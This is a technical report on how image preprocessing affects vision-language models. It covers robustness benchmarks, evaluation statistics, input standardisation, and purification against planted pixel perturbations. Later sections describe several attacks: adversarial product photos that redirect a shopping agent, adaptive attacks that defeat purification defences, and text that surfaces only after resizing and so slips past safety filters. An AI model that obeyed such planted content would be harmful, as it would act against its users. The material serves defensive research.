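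A different set of questions might have given a different drop. A paired bootstrap estimates this uncertainty. In the invented example, the researcher would draw 100 questions at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and calculate the drop on that selection. After thousands of draws, the range spanned by the middle 95 per cent of the drops is a 95 per cent confidence interval. If the interval excludes zero, researchers usually call the drop statistically significant.

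The method is paired because each draw uses the same questions for both versions of the images, so a question that is hard in both versions adds nothing to the uncertainty. For the blur in the example, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 3 to 17 points. Treating the two scores as coming from different sets of questions would give an interval of about −2 to 22 points, which includes zero and would hide a real effect.

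In *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile*, Feng, Lian and colleagues use a paired bootstrap to test whether the style of markers drawn on an image affects accuracy. They also propose a ratio, the variance of the paired difference divided by the variance of the original accuracy. A value of 1 or more is meant to show that the change matters at least as much as the choice of questions. But the ratio mostly reflects the number of flips and does not measure the size of a drop in accuracy. In the invented example, it is 1.5 for resizing, which left accuracy unchanged, and 0.8 for blur, which lowered accuracy by 10 points.

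Flips also increase the number of questions a test needs. If *d* is the true drop and *f* the flip rate, both as fractions, the number of questions needed for an 80 per cent chance of a significant result is roughly:

n = 7.84 × (f − d²) / d²

Detecting a drop of 2 points takes about 1,200 questions if 6 per cent of answers flip, and about 4,700 if 24 per cent do. Testing many alterations can also produce false positives. If none of 133 alterations had any effect, about seven would still appear significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

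Researchers need to send the unaltered images more than once to measure how much a model's answers vary between identical runs, which a bootstrap over questions does not capture. Many models choose their words partly at random, and commercial services can vary even when a developer turns this randomness off. If 10 per cent of answers flip between two identical runs, a flip rate of 24 per cent after resizing is only 14 points above the normal level. This variation matters for GPT-5.2's apparent improvement under JPEG compression, described earlier, because its scores on unaltered images differed by 6.4 points between runs.

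### VLM-RobustBench

Saxena and colleagues tested 42 alterations at three strengths and seven that are either on or off, such as mirroring, for a total of 133 settings. Their main comparison covers nine of the eleven models, leaving out two that reason at length before answering. The table shows the average drop on MMBench for some of the settings.

| Alteration | Average drop |
|---|---|
| "Upsample", factor of 6 | 30.7 points |
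| Strong elastic warping | 25.3 points |
| Vertical flip | 10.3 points |
| Inverted colours | 10.1 points |
| Mild glass blur | 8.1 points |
| Horizontal flip | 6.9 points |
| Swapped colour channels | 3.2 points |
| Greyscale | 3.2 points |
| Brightness cut to a tenth | 1.6 points |

In 304 of the 378 combinations of a model and a mild alteration, accuracy fell by no more than 1 point. The main exception was glass blur, which looks like a view through frosted glass. A person would find the almost black picture much harder to read than one with mild glass blur, but the blur lowered the models' accuracy five times as much.

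The brightness figure needs checking, because another table in the paper gives a drop of 3.99 points for the Qwen models alone. That larger drop can't be right, since accuracy can't fall by more than the share of answers that went from right to wrong, which was only 3.1 per cent for these models. The lower figure is at least consistent with that share.

Some of these alterations can happen by accident. Programmers often swap colour channels by mistake, because the OpenCV library stores colours in the order blue, green, red, while most models expect the reverse. One of the eight EXIF orientation values means a vertical flip, although cameras rarely use it.

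### What "upsample" probably does

The largest drops, up to 33.9 points, came from the "upsample" alteration. The paper lists scale factors of 1.5, 3 and 6 for it and mentions interpolation, but doesn't specify whether the software then crops the enlarged picture, shrinks it back or leaves it at the larger size.

Saxena and colleagues attribute the accuracy lost under "upsample" to resampling artefacts, but other results in their study make this doubtful. Shrinking images to 15 per cent of their size, which discards far more detail than enlargement could, lowered accuracy by only 5 to 10 points. All nine models also lost similar amounts under "upsample", from 26.3 to 33.9 points, although they prepare images very differently. Gemma 3 normally resizes every image to 896 × 896 pixels, so plain enlargement would barely change its input, yet it lost 32.1 points.

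Cropping would explain the results better. If the software enlarged each picture sixfold in width and height and kept only a part the size of the original, the model would see less than 3 per cent of the scene. Without the code this remains a guess, but the 34-point figure is not good evidence that enlarging a whole image does that much harm. Schild and de Melo's tests, in which many answers changed after enlargement, are more relevant.

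### When the right answer changes

A fair test alters the image without changing the right answer. Flipping a picture horizontally swaps left and right, so a model that correctly describes the flipped picture will be marked wrong against the original answer to a question about left and right. Inverting the colours causes the same problem for questions about colour, and a greyscale image may not contain the answer.

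Some of the drops on MMBench are probably inflated because a transformation can change the correct answer. Image style had the largest average drop of any category, 5.30 points, and a filter can turn one style into another. Saxena and colleagues interpret the vertical-flip result as a sign that models have strong expectations about which way up things are. They may well be right, but a stronger test would exclude questions whose answers depend on position, or correct the answer key after each flip.

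They also argue that visible severity is a poor guide to difficulty. A stronger version of an alteration did less damage than a weaker one in 30.2 per cent of cases on MMBench and 56.1 per cent on MMMU-Pro. They rule out chance because every model received the same altered images. That removes one source of randomness, but the results still depend on which questions they sampled. On 324 questions, one answer is worth 0.3 points, and most of the drops were so small that a few answers could reverse their order. If severity had no effect, about 83 per cent of cases would be out of order, so chance could account for many of the reversals.

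Glass blur is a more convincing case because it became less harmful at higher settings in both the Qwen and InternVL families. It shuffles neighbouring pixels and then smooths the result, and the paper lists only the strength of the smoothing as changing. One possible explanation is that stronger smoothing hides the effects of the shuffling.

Reasoning did not make the models more robust. On MMMU-Pro, the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B scored 50.0 per cent on the original images, and the standard version scored 35.2 per cent. With "upsample" at its highest setting, their scores fell to 26.9 and about 26.3 per cent, so almost all of the advantage disappeared. The reasoning models' output is also partly random, and the study does not mention repeated runs for them.

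Saxena and colleagues presented a later version of the study at ICML 2026. It covers 15 models, including the commercial GPT-5.4-mini, and has the same headline figures.

### JPEG quality and model rankings

People who use a leaderboard to choose a model care most about the order of the scores. Feng and colleagues tested whether JPEG quality affects this order. They ranked nine models on two tests, using the default images and versions compressed at quality 70, 80 and 90.

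The first test was the relative-depth part of the BLINK benchmark, in which models pick which of two marked points in a photo is closer to the camera. Rankings shifted considerably with JPEG quality, even for commercial models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the second test, MME, the yes-or-no test described earlier, only one pair of models changed places. Feng and colleagues suggest that judging depth relies more on fine visual detail, which makes it more sensitive to small changes in the pixels.

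The BLINK result depends on very few questions. Each part of the benchmark has only about 100, and the scores on one relative-depth leaderboard in the paper fit a set of just 85:

| Rank | Model | Score | Right answers out of 85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Llama 4 Scout | 89.41% | 76 |
| 2 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.65% | 66 |
| 2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.65% | 66 |
| 4 | InternVL3-8B | 76.47% | 65 |
| 4 | Qwen3-VL-8B | 76.47% | 65 |
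| 6 | GPT-4.1 | 75.29% | 64 |

Two questions separate second place from sixth, so a change in a couple of answers can move a model several places.

All four JPEG conditions used the same questions, so the changes in rank must reflect changes in the models' answers. Without repeated runs on identical files, it is unclear whether compression changed those answers or the models' answers vary from run to run. The paper reports only ranks for this experiment, without scores or confidence intervals. Its introduction describes the JPEG effect as statistically significant, but the published significance tests concern marker styles.

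The choice of questions limits how widely the result applies. Feng and colleagues drew 1,000 random sets of 100 questions from a larger collection of the same kind, and the change in questions alone altered the models' ranking. At an accuracy of 75 per cent, a score based on 100 questions has a margin of error of about 8.5 points either way.

The comparison with MME may also exaggerate the difference between the tasks. If the models' scores are further apart on MME, their ranks will stay the same even if just as many answers flip. Comparing flip rates on the two tests would show whether the tasks differ in sensitivity. The experiment is a good reason to keep JPEG quality constant when comparing closely matched models, but it doesn't establish that mild compression makes models worse at judging depth.

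### Single tries and consistent answers

Accuracy on one version of each image is also a poor guide to how often a model would answer a question correctly on every version. In the invented example, the model answered 80 questions correctly on the original images, but only 55 to 68 of those stayed correct in all three altered versions, depending on whether the alterations affected the same questions.

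Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured a similar gap with 544 simple questions, some about images, in groups of four closely related versions. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to succeed consistently across repeated runs and related questions, their average score fell to 85.8 per cent.

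Part of this fall comes from requiring four correct answers. A model with a 97 per cent chance of success on each independent try would get all four right only 88.5 per cent of the time. The questions were also unusually likely to cause errors, because the researchers kept a question only if at least one of five models had failed it in four attempts. The gap therefore doesn't show how reliable models are on ordinary easy questions.

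Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the remaining wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. Kelly and colleagues varied the questions and repeated the runs but did not vary the preprocessing, so it is unknown how many of these errors a different image size or format would have prevented.

*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) applies a similar idea to text, asking each question in at least five wordings. This separates the questions a model can answer in at least one wording from those it answers reliably. The same design would work for images, using several sizes and file formats instead of several wordings. Li and colleagues used something close to this design when they tested twelve image sizes, but their stability measures compare average accuracy, so they miss cases where some answers change from right to wrong and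 as many others change from wrong to right.

### What an evaluation report must state

Feng and colleagues recommend that evaluators standardise and report JPEG quality, input resolution and numerical precision (how many bits the software uses for each number in its calculations). They also ask for confidence intervals and an analysis of how stable the rankings are. The problems described in this section and earlier ones suggest a longer list:

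| Part of the test | What to state |
|---|---|
| Image files | Format, dimensions, JPEG quality and chroma subsampling of the files sent |
| Conversion | Background colour for transparent images, and whether software applied the orientation tag |
| Resizing | Final size, filter, smoothing, and the name and version of the library |
| Alterations | Every setting and the order of the steps, including any cropping |
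| Model | Exact version, processor settings or "detail" level, numerical precision, and date of the test |
| Answers | Prompt, randomness setting, output limit and number of runs |
| Scoring | Number of questions asked and scored, and how failed or unclear outputs counted |
| Results | Accuracy with and without images, harmful and helpful flips, and paired confidence intervals |

VLM-RobustBench meets many of these requirements, since the paper gives its prompts, random seeds and the strength of each alteration. However, it does not describe "upsample", so its most striking result can be interpreted in different ways. Saxena and colleagues said they would release their code, which would settle such questions.

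For commercial models, nobody outside the company can fill in every row. Feng and colleagues suggest treating models with hidden internals as a separate group. Evaluators can still save the exact files they send and resend a few later to detect some changes in the service.

Feng and colleagues also advise treating two models as tied when their confidence intervals overlap substantially. This is sensible when only the overall scores are available, but it can miss real differences between models that answered the same questions. In the invented example, the separate intervals for 80 and 70 per cent overlap, but the paired interval for the difference excludes zero.

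Paired intervals require the result for each question, which few papers print. If researchers published a file with every answer to every version of each image, readers could calculate the intervals and flip rates themselves. They could also check how many questions the researchers scored, without working it out from rounded percentages.

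## A fixed input procedure: what standardisation removes and what it leaves

Developers can standardise images themselves before sending them to any model, including a commercial one. No published study appears to have compared a VLM's answers before and after a complete procedure of this kind. The argument for it is based on known faults and on measurements of individual steps.

### Ten steps in order

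| Step | Action | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the file type and dimensions, and refuse unsupported or enormous files | A small file that unpacks into gigabytes of pixels |
| 2 | Decode the file, and stop if there is an error | A page with its lower half missing |
| 3 | Apply the orientation tag, then delete it | Sideways photos, or a second rotation by later software |
| 4 | Choose a frame, or refuse animations | An animated chart that shows only its empty axes |
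| 5 | Convert to 8-bit sRGB, using the file's colour profile | Wrong colours, or a picture that turns white |
| 6 | Composite onto a stated background | Labels that vanish, or hidden colours that appear |
| 7 | Resize at most once, with a named filter that smooths | Aliasing, broken lines and unknown coordinates |
| 8 | Save without further lossy compression | Blurred letters and repeated JPEG damage |
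| 9 | Record the settings and software versions | Changes that nobody can trace |
| 10 | Keep the exact file sent | Errors that nobody can reproduce |

The image loader in vLLM follows part of this order. Besides the orientation and background steps described earlier, it checks the pixel count against a limit before loading the pixels, and keeps the original file's bytes alongside the converted image.

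The published loader code still seems to miss some transparent images. It returns any image that Pillow already classes as RGB before it checks for transparency, so an RGB file with a tRNS chunk would skip compositing. Checking for transparency before checking the image mode would be safer.

The colour profile in step 5 defines which colours a file's numbers represent. Many phones save photos in Display P3, which covers a wider range of colours than sRGB, the usual standard for screens. The red that sRGB stores as (255, 0, 0) is (234, 51, 35) in Display P3, so software that ignores the profile gives the model a duller red. This hardly affects reading text, but it could matter for a question about a medical test strip.

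Bit depth is the number of bits per colour value. Some scanners store 65,536 levels instead of 256. Dividing by 257 converts the larger scale to the smaller one, so a level of 30,000 becomes 117, a mid-grey. If the software instead sets every value above 255 to 255, that pixel and nearly all the others turn white.

The order of preprocessing steps matters because some steps use information that others destroy or mix. Suppose a white box borders a transparent area whose stored colour is black, and the image shrinks to half its width, so that one pixel from each merges into one. Compositing onto white first gives two white pixels, which average to 255. Resizing first averages the stored colours to 127.5 and the opacity to 0.5, and compositing onto white then gives 0.5 × 127.5 + 0.5 × 255 = 191, which leaves an artificial grey outline around the box. Pillow avoids this by weighting colours by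 their opacity when it resizes, but not every library does.

Orientation can go wrong in a similar way. A phone stores a portrait photo sideways, as 4,032 × 3,024 pixels, and a program calculates a target of 1,344 × 1,008 from those dimensions. If the program then turns the photo upright and resizes it to that target, everything in the photo comes out 1.8 times too wide.

Step 8 normally means using PNG, but large photographs may exceed the upload limit in that format. Anthropic accepts at most 10 MB per image after base64 encoding, which makes a file about a third larger, so the original file can be at most about 7.5 MB. Both limits are halved on Amazon Bedrock. When a PNG would be too large, compressing the image once as a high-quality JPEG is a reasonable exception.

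### White, black or a chosen background

Since no single background suits every file, a program can choose the one with the most contrast. Only colours that touch a transparent area matter, because a label on a solid panel brings its own background. If those colours have brightness *C*₁, *C*₂ and so on, the program picks the background *B* that makes the smallest difference as large as possible:

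B = the value that maximises min |Cᵢ − B|

The table gives that smallest difference for three backgrounds.

| Colours touching the transparent area | White (255) | Black (0) | Grey (128) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black text | 255 | 0 | 128 |
| White text | 0 | 255 | 127 |
| Black and white text | 0 | 0 | 127 |
| Black text and grey gridlines (128) | 127 | 0 | 0 |

Grey is the only one of the three that keeps both black and white text visible, but it halves the contrast, which could make small letters unreadable to some models. Choosing the background by contrast also makes it depend on the content. Adding one white label to a chart could switch its background, so the model could receive quite different images for two nearly identical charts.

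A sensible compromise is to use the background colour of the page where people see the file, if the program knows it, and white otherwise. The program would change this background only when the contrast falls below a set minimum, and would record the change. Nobody appears to have measured which rule gives the most accurate answers.

### Rejecting or shrinking

Services treat oversized images differently. A4 paper scanned at 600 dots per inch measures 4,960 × 7,016 pixels, and the published rules give these results:

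| Service and setting | What happens to the scan |
|---|---|
| Claude, default | Shrinks to 924 × 1,307 or 1,623 × 2,296, depending on the model |
| Claude, set to reject | Returns an error with the largest size that fits |
| GPT-6 Astra, default | Returns an error, because the scan needs 34,100 patches |
| GPT-6 Astra, "high" | Shrinks to at most 2,500 patches |
| GPT-5.5, default | Shrinks to at most 10,000 patches |

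Anthropic lets developers choose this setting for each image, so a single request can protect a screenshot from shrinking while allowing a logo to be resized. The token-counting service applies the same check, so developers can find an oversized image before paying for an answer. The setting isn't available for PDF files. OpenAI doesn't document a setting that prevents all resizing, and even "original" detail shrinks large images on GPT-5.5, so developers have to calculate the size in advance.

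Rejecting an oversized image works well when a program can respond to the error, for example by cutting the page into sections. It is the better choice for tasks that involve coordinates or small print. An app for the general public will usually have to shrink the image, since its users can do little with an error about patches, but it can warn them when the letters become too small.

### Cropping or shrinking

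A crop keeps detail that shrinking would remove, but it helps only if it contains the relevant part of the picture. Cakiroglu and colleagues tested this by having Qwen2.5-VL-7B judge whether each of 1,280 steps from worked solutions to visual problems was right or wrong. Using a higher-resolution crop for every step lowered the model's average probability for the correct verdict by 0.021. Using the best of ten crops for each step raised it by 0.035, but choosing that crop required knowing the correct verdict.

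A crop also removes the surroundings. In *ResVision* (2026), the AllSpark Team gave Qwen3.8-Flash-Next enlarged details from 50 images and asked it to relate each detail to the full scene. With both the crop and the whole image, it succeeded in 72 per cent of cases at every enlargement tested. With only the crop, enlarged 1.5 to 4 times, it succeeded in 40 to 58 per cent. These figures are rough because the sample is small, and the task is about location, so a crop alone might do less harm when the model only has to read a line of print. Sending both is still a sensible precaution, and it adds little input because the whole image can be a small version.

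### One fixed size or native resolution

Resizing every image to one fixed size is simple, but stretching images to fit can cause large errors. The clearest measurement comes from models other than VLMs. *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model* (2026) tested models that measure an unborn baby's head on images from a cheap handheld ultrasound probe. Stretching the images gave an average error of 49.45 mm. Letterboxing, which keeps the proportions and fills the rest of the frame with a border, reduced the error to 16.59 mm with the same images and models.

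Stretching squashed the heads along one axis, so the models underestimated the size of every head. It also made the predictions of five separately trained models vary far more, with a standard deviation of 12.03 mm, compared with 0.57 mm without it. Even the best preprocessing left a 6.9-fold gap between the devices. Stretching caused such a large error partly because the task was to measure a shape, and it would probably affect a VLM less if the task were to name an object.

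A native-resolution encoder takes each image at its original size and proportions, up to some limit. *Native Visual Understanding* (2025) compares a native-resolution model limited to 1,260 × 1,260 pixels with one fixed at 336 × 336. Both use the same 7-billion-parameter language model. The native-resolution model scored 1.2 to 3.7 points higher on the three tests with scores for both. The comparison doesn't separate the benefit of keeping the original proportions from that of having far more pixels.

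*NVIDIA Nemotron Nano V2 VL* (2025) comes closer to comparing methods, because NVIDIA trained versions of the same model with tiles and with whole images at native resolution. The native-resolution version matched or outperformed the tiled one on several benchmarks.

Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash recognised typography best at the images' original size. Doubling the size lowered GPT-5.2's score by 4.4 points, and shrinking the images to a quarter lowered both models' scores by more than 12. They conclude that the models are calibrated to the image sizes in their training data. Part of the loss may come from the test itself, because a quarter of the questions seem to concern font size, and the right answer to those arguably changes when the image is resized. With the images doubled, GPT-5.2 did no better than guessing on font size but improved at recognising font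 families.

A procedure can also fix the rule and let the size vary. *ResVision* estimates how fine an image's typical detail is and enlarges the image until that detail is coarse enough for the model's tokens. If a pattern repeats *f* times per pixel, a token covers *p* pixels and the image grows by a factor *s*, the number of repeats per token is:

ν = p × f / s

If hatching repeats every 8 pixels, a token 32 pixels wide covers four repeats. Doubling the image's width and height reduces that to two repeats per token but uses four times as many tokens, so the method sets a token budget and keeps simple pictures small. Across 29 benchmarks, this resizing alone raised average accuracy by 2.8 points for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and by 1.6 points for both Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

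Fitting every image to one size with added borders, like forcing a configuration, is best suited to a collection of similar scans. For mixed images, it seems better to keep each image's proportions and resize only when the model's limits or the size of the detail require it.

### One final image for the person, the filter and the model

Many services run a safety filter, a separate program that checks for forbidden content or planted instructions. If the filter checks the uploaded file but the model receives a smaller version, the filter misses text that appears only after shrinking. Similarly, a filter that places transparent images on a white background can miss text that becomes visible when the model's pipeline uses black. Services can prevent this by finishing the conversions first, then giving the result to both the filter and the model and showing it to the user, as Trail of Bits advises.

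With Claude, a developer can get close to this by resizing the image with Anthropic's published function and setting the server to reject any image it would have to shrink. If the file is an upright, opaque PNG, the server then only pads its edges. The filter is harder to align because it is often a neural network with its own input size, so it may shrink the shared image again and miss small text that the model can read.

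A preview of the final image lets a person spot a sideways page, a missing label or text that the original lacked. It should show one image pixel per screen pixel, since a browser that scales the picture to fit a window resamples it again. It should also appear beside the original, because neither image alone may reveal a loss. In Cakiroglu and colleagues' image pairs, a mark visible at full size left no trace after resizing, so a person would have to compare the two versions to notice that it was missing.

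A preview doesn't show how the model uses the image it receives. The model may overlook a number that a person can read easily, and encoders pick up traces of compression too faint for people to see. But if a careful person can't read a digit in the final image, that is a good reason to distrust the model's reading.

### What a fixed procedure cannot do

Standardisation cannot recover detail that was lost before the file arrived. If a fax machine erased the decimal point in an amount, the image will still show the wrong amount after careful decoding and good filtering.

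A fixed input procedure also preserves misleading content that anyone can see. A "PAID" sticker on an invoice, or a poster with instructions for AI systems, passes through every step intact, as it should. Whether the model treats the invoice as paid or follows the poster's instructions depends on its training and on the system around it.

Standardising the input also leaves limits inside the model. In one of *ResVision*'s tests, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next counted objects in a row ten tokens wide. It was right at least 93 per cent of the time when there were fewer objects than tokens, 27 per cent with ten objects, and never with more. A simple classifier could recover every count from the same tokens, so the information had reached the language model. Choosing a larger size can avoid this limit for a particular image but can't remove it. A fixed procedure also doesn't stop small changes in size from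 switching the configuration, unless it fixes the dimensions too.

Wide adoption of a single procedure creates a further drawback. If everyone halves images with the bicubic filter, the same patterns disappear for everyone, including the person who checks the preview, whereas varied pipelines would at least produce different results. With bicubic halving, the smallest of Cakiroglu and colleagues' vanishing patterns changes pixels by only a few levels. With Lanczos, the smallest such pattern would need changes of more than 63,000 levels, which is impossible because a pixel has only 256. But no filter they tested is immune at every scale, so switching everyone to Lanczos would only change which patterns disappear. A second check with a different filter or scale is more useful than a search for the perfect filter.

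### Training on varied images

Developers can also train the model to handle varied inputs, for example by mixing resizing methods or adding an adaptor for compressed images. This can help with files damaged before they reach the input procedure, but it requires access to the model's weights and covers only the kinds of damage in the training data. It also can't recover a label that compositing has erased.

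A fixed procedure and training work well together because the procedure removes differences that serve no purpose, such as those from the choice of decoder, so training can focus on differences that no procedure can remove, such as those from bad scans.

### Several renderings of one image

Another option is to ask the same question about several versions of an image and compare the answers. Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Test-Time Augmentation for LLMs*, tested majority voting with Claude 4.5 Haiku on MMMU, a set of university-level questions with images. They rotated the images by up to 3 degrees and changed brightness and contrast by up to 5 per cent. The published scores fit 398 questions:

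| Method | Answers combined | Score | Right answers out of 398 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 1 | 66.08% | 263 |
| Same input repeated | 6 | 67.09% | 267 |
| Altered images | 6 | 67.59% | 269 |
| Reworded questions | 2 | 68.09% | 271 |
| Altered images and reworded questions | 4 | 65.08% | 259 |

Altering the images produced six more correct answers than asking once, but only two more than asking six times with the same image. Kozodoi and colleagues recommend rewording the question instead. The gain from rewording must come from the new wording itself or from chance, because a vote between two answers, with ties broken at random, is no more accurate on average than a single answer.

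The small gains also suggest that the answers tend to be wrong on the same questions. If each were independently right 66 per cent of the time, a majority vote of five would be right 78 per cent of the time.

Kaya, Elliott and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Efficient Test-Time Scaling for Small Vision-Language Models*, combined the versions while the model was writing. At each step, their method averages the probabilities that the model gives to the next token across *N* versions:

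p̄(v) = (1/N) × Σ pᵢ(v)

Suppose a model reads the same digit in three versions of a receipt, and the probability it assigns to 6 is 0.4, 0.9 and 0.3, with the rest going to 8. A vote picks 8 by two to one, but the average picks 6, at 0.53, because the strong preference for 6 in one version outweighs the weaker preferences for 8 in the other two.

Using eight altered versions of each image and question raised the small model SmolVLM2-2.2B's average score over nine tests from 43.8 to 47.9 and roughly doubled the time per question. Nearly half of this gain comes from two tests on which the model had originally scored zero. Those zeros seem more likely to reflect wrongly formatted answers than an inability to interpret the images. Scores on reading tests changed little, rising from 72.9 to 73.4 on OCRBench and falling from 73.2 to 72.8 on TextVQA.

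Neither study varied the background, file format or compression, so they are weak evidence about the artefacts described here. For these artefacts, disagreement between readings is probably more useful as a warning than as a way to raise accuracy. A program could have the model read a transparent chart on both white and black backgrounds, or an invoice total from both the whole page and a crop, and send any conflicting readings to a person. At Anthropic's prices, a 3,840 × 2,160 screenshot costs about 2 cents on Claude Opus 5.5, so a second rendering is affordable where an error would be expensive. Agreement is weaker evidence that a reading is correct, because if a scan has lost its decimal point, every rendering of it will show 150.

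## Resizing and recompression as a defence against planted perturbations

The resizing and compression that damage small print can also damage a pattern planted in an image to influence the model. Some researchers therefore propose deliberately processing every image before the model receives it, a defence known as input purification.

### Why processing might help

A planted perturbation usually consists of many small changes to pixel values, tuned to work together, so altering those values slightly may stop it from working. For example, if the pattern adds 8 levels to one pixel and subtracts 8 from the next, shrinking the image to half its width averages the two pixels and cancels the changes, while a black letter with strokes several pixels thick stays black.

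JPEG's rounding can have the same effect. With a step of 16, a coefficient of 37 decodes to 32. If the perturbation raises it to 39, it still decodes to 32, so the change is lost. But if the perturbation raises it to 41, it decodes to 48, so rounding turns a difference of 4 into one of 16.

The argument for resizing and recompression as a defence depends on three assumptions, any of which can be false: planted patterns are fragile, the visible content survives the processing, and the attacker hasn't prepared for it.

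### Early results with image classifiers

Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, tested the idea on a network that names the object in a photo. They tried five kinds of processing:

- cropping and rescaling
- reducing the number of colour levels
- JPEG at quality 75
- rebuilding the image from a random selection of its pixels
- "quilting", which replaces each small patch with a similar one from clean photos

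The network correctly classified 76 per cent of unaltered photos and almost none of the attacked ones. Averaging its predictions over 30 random crops raised accuracy on attacked photos to between 40 and 60 per cent. Quilting and rebuilding raised it to between 30 and 40 per cent, but quilting also severely reduced accuracy on unaltered photos. Retraining the network on processed images helped considerably. However, JPEG and colour reduction were weak defences when the attacker had access to the retrained network but did not know about the processing.

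Guo and colleagues expected the better methods to withstand informed attackers too. Strong attacks calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the answer, then adjust the pixels step by step. Rounding and random choices interfere with that calculation.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) showed that attackers can work around this interference by using approximations and averaging over the random choices. Their attacks reduced accuracy under the strongest of Guo's defences to 0 per cent, even with the smallest perturbation the original study had considered. They assumed that the attacker knows the procedure, and conceded in a footnote that quilting may hold up better if its exact details stay secret.

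Guo's defence was one of nine in the case study, all accepted at the same conference. Seven worked by obstructing the attacker's calculation, and the new attacks defeated six of them completely and one partly. One of the six resized each image to a random size and padded it at random. Its designers reported 32.8 per cent accuracy under their strongest attack and said a more thorough attack was computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues carried out such an attack and reduced accuracy to zero.

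They concluded that every proposed defence needs testing against an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with full knowledge of the finished defence. They also pointed out that an attacker needs only one method that works, whereas a defender has to show that none does.

### Two patterns with benign purposes

Two studies from 2026 measured how well optimised pixel patterns survive ordinary processing. Neither pattern was an attack.

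In *Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART*, Chudoba, Alyaev and colleagues (2026) used an image to make a model better at text tasks, such as arithmetic word problems. They left the model unchanged and adjusted the pixels of a 256 × 256 image until attaching it to each question improved the answers. They then altered the finished image files. The table shows average accuracy over five tasks, in per cent.

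| Image attached to the question | Qwen3.5-0.8B | LFM2-VL-1.6B | Qwen2-VL-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4 | 17.2 | 5.7 |
| Optimised image, unaltered | 59.4 | 45.4 | 44.1 |
| Enlarged to 512 × 512 | 37.9 | 21.1 | 5.1 |
| Shrunk to 128 × 128 | 35.4 | 24.9 | 5.3 |
| JPEG, quality 95, halved colour resolution | 54.2 | 41.2 | 10.1 |
| JPEG, quality 50, halved colour resolution | 43.1 | 32.2 | 6.3 |
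| JPEG, quality 75, full colour resolution | 59.8 | 45.4 | 42.0 |

Resizing caused a drop of 21 to 39 points, which removed most or all of the benefit. Enlarging a picture discards almost no detail, so the drop probably comes from how the pattern lines up with the model's patches. Shrinking the image to 128 pixels and then enlarging it to its original size, which loses fine detail, caused a similar drop.

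JPEG weakened the planted pattern mainly through chroma subsampling. Halving the colour resolution and saving the result without further loss reproduced the whole effect of JPEG at quality 95. At full colour resolution, even JPEG at quality 75 reduced the pattern's effect by at most 2.1 points. JPEG's rounding may have left most of the pattern in place because the pattern was strong, with three quarters of the pixel values differing from the starting picture by more than 8 levels.

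A damaged pattern may still do harm. Qwen3.5-0.8B did worse with the resized image than with no image. Damaging an attacker's pattern might likewise prevent the answer the attacker intended without restoring the correct one.

Xing, Akbari and colleagues (2026), in *PrivMark*, used perturbations to protect privacy. They changed each colour value in a photo by at most 26 levels so that a model would say less about the age, gender, race, eye colour and weight of the people shown. Suppression is the percentage reduction in such mentions when the model describes the photo. The refusal rate is the share of direct questions about these attributes that the model declines to answer. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5:

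| Protected photo | Suppression | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 59.8% | 72.7% |
| Resized to 0.9 times its size | 57.1% | 71.2% |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 50.5% | 44.8% |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 29.4% | 23.7% |

Without protection, the model refused only 2.8 per cent of the questions, so some of the effect remained even at quality 50. The suppression figure at that quality is harder to interpret, because the study doesn't report how much compression alone reduces such mentions in unprotected photos.

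Resizing hardly affected this pattern, although it ruined the one made by Chudoba and colleagues. The change in size was much smaller here, and LLaVA-1.5 resizes every image to a fixed size anyway, so its input may have changed little. How well resizing works as a defence therefore seems to depend on the scaling factor and the model.

*DP^2-VL (2026)* describes another protective pattern, meant to stop models trained on private photos from learning who the people in them are and how they are connected. The pattern partly survived JPEG compression, though quality 50 weakened it more than quality 75. Purification with a generative network, a stronger method, weakened it further.

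An attacker would use the same basic method as these studies, optimising pixels to change the behaviour of a fixed model. The studies show that processing that many apps apply routinely can remove much of the effect of such patterns, though the loss ranges from almost nothing to everything.

They do not show how often an attack would fail. Neither ART nor PrivMark trained its patterns to survive processing, which an attacker could do. Processing may also disrupt an image that improves answers to hundreds of different questions more easily than one that only has to cause a single mistake. An attacker can try several times, whereas a privacy pattern has to work every time.

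Purification also affects added patterns regardless of their purpose. A service that recompresses every upload at quality 50 might weaken some attacks, but it would also remove about half of PrivMark's suppression. Xing and colleagues treat compression at that level as an attack on their method.

### Attackers who prepare for the processing

The main recent evaluation for VLMs is *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026). They tested a shopping agent built on Qwen3-VL-8B, whose task was to choose the product the user had asked for from a page showing five. The attacker altered the photo of a wrong product to make the agent choose it. The changes, of up to 64 levels, were visible, but people could still recognise the products.

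The researchers compared simple processing with diffusion purifiers, which add random noise to an image and then use a generative network to remove the noise, ideally along with the planted pattern. The table shows how often the agent chose correctly under attack.

| Defence | Accuracy lost on clean pages | Attacker unaware of the defence | Attacker aware of the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 60 | 3.0 points | 40.0% | 8.3% |
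| Random noise | 3.4 points | 39.6% | 12.1% |
| Diffusion, standard | 3.0 points | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| Diffusion, stronger | 5.3 points | 89.2% | 80.8% |

JPEG may have contributed very little even in the second column. Some of the patterns had been designed to survive ordinary web processing, though not this defence. With no defence, these patterns redirected the agent on 37 of 60 pages, so the agent was right on at most 23. With JPEG at quality 60, it was right on 24.

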